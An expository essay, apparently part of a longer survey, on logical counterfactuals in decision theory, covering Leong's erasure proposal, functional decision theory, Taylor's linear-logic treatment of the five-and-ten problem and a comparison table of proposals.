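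Sometimes the agent needs the knowledge it has forgotten to evaluate its options. Suppose that after taking one box it will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both it will choose between nothing and $10 million. If it forgets that it maximises money, it can't tell what it would do next, so the first choice has no definite value, but if it remembers, the first choice is already settled. Leong solves this by comparing whole plans that cover all three choices. The best plan is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

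Leong describes the scheme as informal, and it lacks a rule for what to erase. His earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, shows why such a rule matters. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will in fact choose A. Player 2 is told either that Player 1 will choose A or that both players will make the same choice. Both statements are true, and nothing else in the situation differs. After the first message, Player 2 will think, "If I chose B, Player 1 would still choose A," but after the second, "If I chose B, so would Player 1." Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about what one knows than about the physical state of the world.

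Choosing B is worth nothing in either case, so the difference doesn't affect the decision here. It would in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player knows that her opponent will cooperate and that he will do the same as she does. Only cooperation is consistent with this, so she has to forget something before she can compare her options. If she forgets his move, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better. If she forgets that their moves match, cooperating is still worth 2 but defecting is worth 3, so defecting is better. Both ways of forgetting leave consistent possibilities, so consistency alone doesn't settle the old dispute between causal decision theory and its rivals.

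### Setting the output of a function

Researchers at MIRI developed functional decision theory, which keeps the supposition that Leong rejects. It treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function, and an agent using it considers what would happen if that function returned something else. Two processes that involve the same calculation, as an agent and its predictor may, are called subjunctively dependent on each other. The theory gives the calculation its own point in a causal graph, as in the repaired graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, and the agent supposes a change at that point instead of at the action.

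For the robot, this means A returns Y. The text of A, the programmers and the past stay the same, and the robot still reads A. The output of every other machine that performs the same calculation changes too. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* presents this as an improvement on causal decision theory, in which the robot's action changes but its copies' actions don't. But the graph still contains a false statement about f(x), and someone has to decide which other mathematical facts change with it.

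A coin toss illustrates the difficulty. Suppose you guessed heads and the coin landed tails. If you had guessed tails, it would still have landed tails. But we could also describe the same events by your guess and whether it was wrong. If we then change the guess and keep "the guess was wrong" fixed, we conclude that the coin would have landed heads. We can reject this conclusion because we know that a guess doesn't influence a coin. We have no such causal knowledge about mathematical facts. Logical induction can assign probabilities to combinations of facts, but we can't use these to decide which fact to hold fixed when we change another.

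It is also unclear how far a change should spread among agents. When a functional decision theorist considers defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it supposes that its exact copies defect too. Perhaps it should also suppose that every other agent that follows the theory defects, including those in quite different situations. If the change extends to anyone who has ever reasoned a little like this, it may include our distant ancestors, who might then have defected on each other and died out. Most examples avoid the issue because they contain only exact copies and agents whose reasoning is completely unrelated.

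Pure mathematics raises similar questions. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would presumably still be 4. But would a particular set of numbers refute the theorem, or only some unspecified set?

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to draw the missing graph, with statements as points and inferences as arrows. But if every premise gets an arrow to the conclusion, the graph doesn't distinguish a conclusion that needs several premises together from one that has several independent proofs. Removing one premise would undermine the conclusion only in the first case. The post calls its own attempt unworkable as it stands.

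In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein add that a detailed model of the world contains molecules, not algorithms, and that nobody has a general method for finding the algorithms in it. They also doubt that the question makes sense for every program, or even that such questions mean anything at all. If we can ask what would happen if a program that always returns Low chose High, can we ask the same about a rock with the word "Low" written on it? They hope that a better theory of logical uncertainty might help.

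### Valid until refuted

A 2022 LessWrong post proposed that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent as long as the agent does not explicitly know that it is false. To know something explicitly, the agent must have it in mind or be able to work it out with almost no effort. An agent can know the rules of multiplication without explicitly knowing the factors of 3,871.

Someone who hasn't tried to factorise 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is three times as large, is not. The inference is sound whether or not 3,871 is prime. If she later discovers that 3,871 is 49 × 79, the supposition is no longer valid, and she drops any conclusions that depended only on it. Similarly, an agent that is still deliberating can suppose various outputs for its own decision function, but once it has decided, only the actual output is a valid supposition.

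The proposal aims to ensure that a supposition affects only statements that intuitively depend on it and does not imply everything. "2 + 2 = 5" fails on both counts, because accommodating it would mean changing nearly every sum. "3,871 is prime" seems to pass as long as the agent doesn't know that the number is composite. In principle it also implies that 2 + 2 = 5, but to discover this the agent would have to do the calculation that refutes the supposition.

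This protects the agent from conclusions it already knows to be absurd, but not from those that are merely false, because it tests when the agent may suppose something without determining what the agent should infer from it. An agent might prove that the $10 is worth nothing before it works out that it won't take the $10. At Troll Bridge, the agent never refutes "I cross", so the supposition stays valid, and by Löb's theorem it still implies that the bridge explodes.

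Like nonrealism, the proposal has trouble judging a choice afterwards. "A returns Y" is valid for the robot while it deliberates, but invalid once the robot has run the simulation. It was never valid for the second robot, which knew the result in advance.

### Options that one can use only once

Taylor returned to nonrealism after modelling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic. Unlike ordinary logic, where one can use a premise as often as one likes, linear logic treats a premise as a resource that is consumed when used. For example, if a vending machine sells a candy bar for a dollar and a gumball for a dollar, someone with one dollar can buy either but not both.

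Taylor models being at the moment of choice as such a resource, which she calls Start. One rule converts Start into End and $5, and another converts it into End and $10. A proof that gets from Start to $10 is also a plan for getting the money, and the agent looks for the proof that yields the most money.

She then adds the agent's source code, M. Taking a bill produces the money and a record of the action, and from this record the agent may infer that M returned that action. It can't infer from the text of M what it will do. The record is an ordinary fact, so the agent can use it more than once, for example to work out what a copy of M does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

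In this logic, there can't be facts about both what happens if the agent takes the $5 and what happens if it takes the $10, because stating both would use Start twice. But the rules allow the agent to construct either proof. Taylor takes the logic to describe the world, where only one thing happens, and the freedom to construct different proofs to describe the agent's choice. She came to worry less about global accounting than about policy-dependent source code, which requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

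Spurious conditionals can still arise if the agent learns beforehand that M returns "five". Taking the $10 would then imply a contradiction, from which the agent could derive that it gets a million dollars. An agent that maximises guaranteed money would therefore take the $10, so it can't have learned correctly that M returns "five". Taylor says this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution. When a reader asked what linear logic adds, she replied that her version doesn't need an infinite proof search, handles a series of choices better and makes each step seem natural. Leong was less impressed that her version handles the five-and-ten problem. He first argued that the problem arises only in systems that use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. Taylor answered that evidential decision theory can fail there too. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, but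 still thought it hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

The model also depends on M having no limit on its running time. If M had to answer within a fixed number of steps, the agent could run it for that many steps and find out what it was going to do. Taylor notes that the construction would then fail.

If the robot asks about Y, these proposals have it suppose quite different things:

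| Reading | What the robot supposes | What stays fixed | What is left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual nonrealism | it takes Y, while it doesn't know its action | what it knows so far | any comparison for someone who knows its action |
| Policy-dependent source code | it has a policy of taking Y and reads other code | logic and mathematics | which code, and which history led to it |
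| Program substitution | A′ runs in place of A | the rest of the program | where A′ came from, and which other programs change |
| Erasure | it has forgotten its action and whatever reveals it | everything not erased | what to erase |
| Functional decision theory | A returns Y | the text of A and the past | which other mathematical facts change |
| Ignorance as the test | A returns Y, until it learns otherwise | what it explicitly knows | which inferences to trust |
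| Linear logic | it uses the rule for Y | the rules for each option | what happens on both options at once |

Demski's subjective counterfactuals would fill some of these gaps with the agent's own beliefs, but he acknowledges in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he hasn't constructed a theory that does this.

Leong has since argued that nobody can justify one of these schemes without already using counterfactuals. He rejects Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so he thinks counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. To show that one construction is better than another, we would imagine adopting each and ask how well it would serve us in various circumstances. Both steps already use counterfactuals. He offered a $1,000 prize for the best essay on this circularity. One reader replied that all knowledge is circular in this way, and that we stop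 asking for further justification when a concept is good enough for our purpose. Leong thinks counterfactuals are a special case because so much of our other reasoning involves them. Explaining what a chair is relies much less on the concept of a chair.
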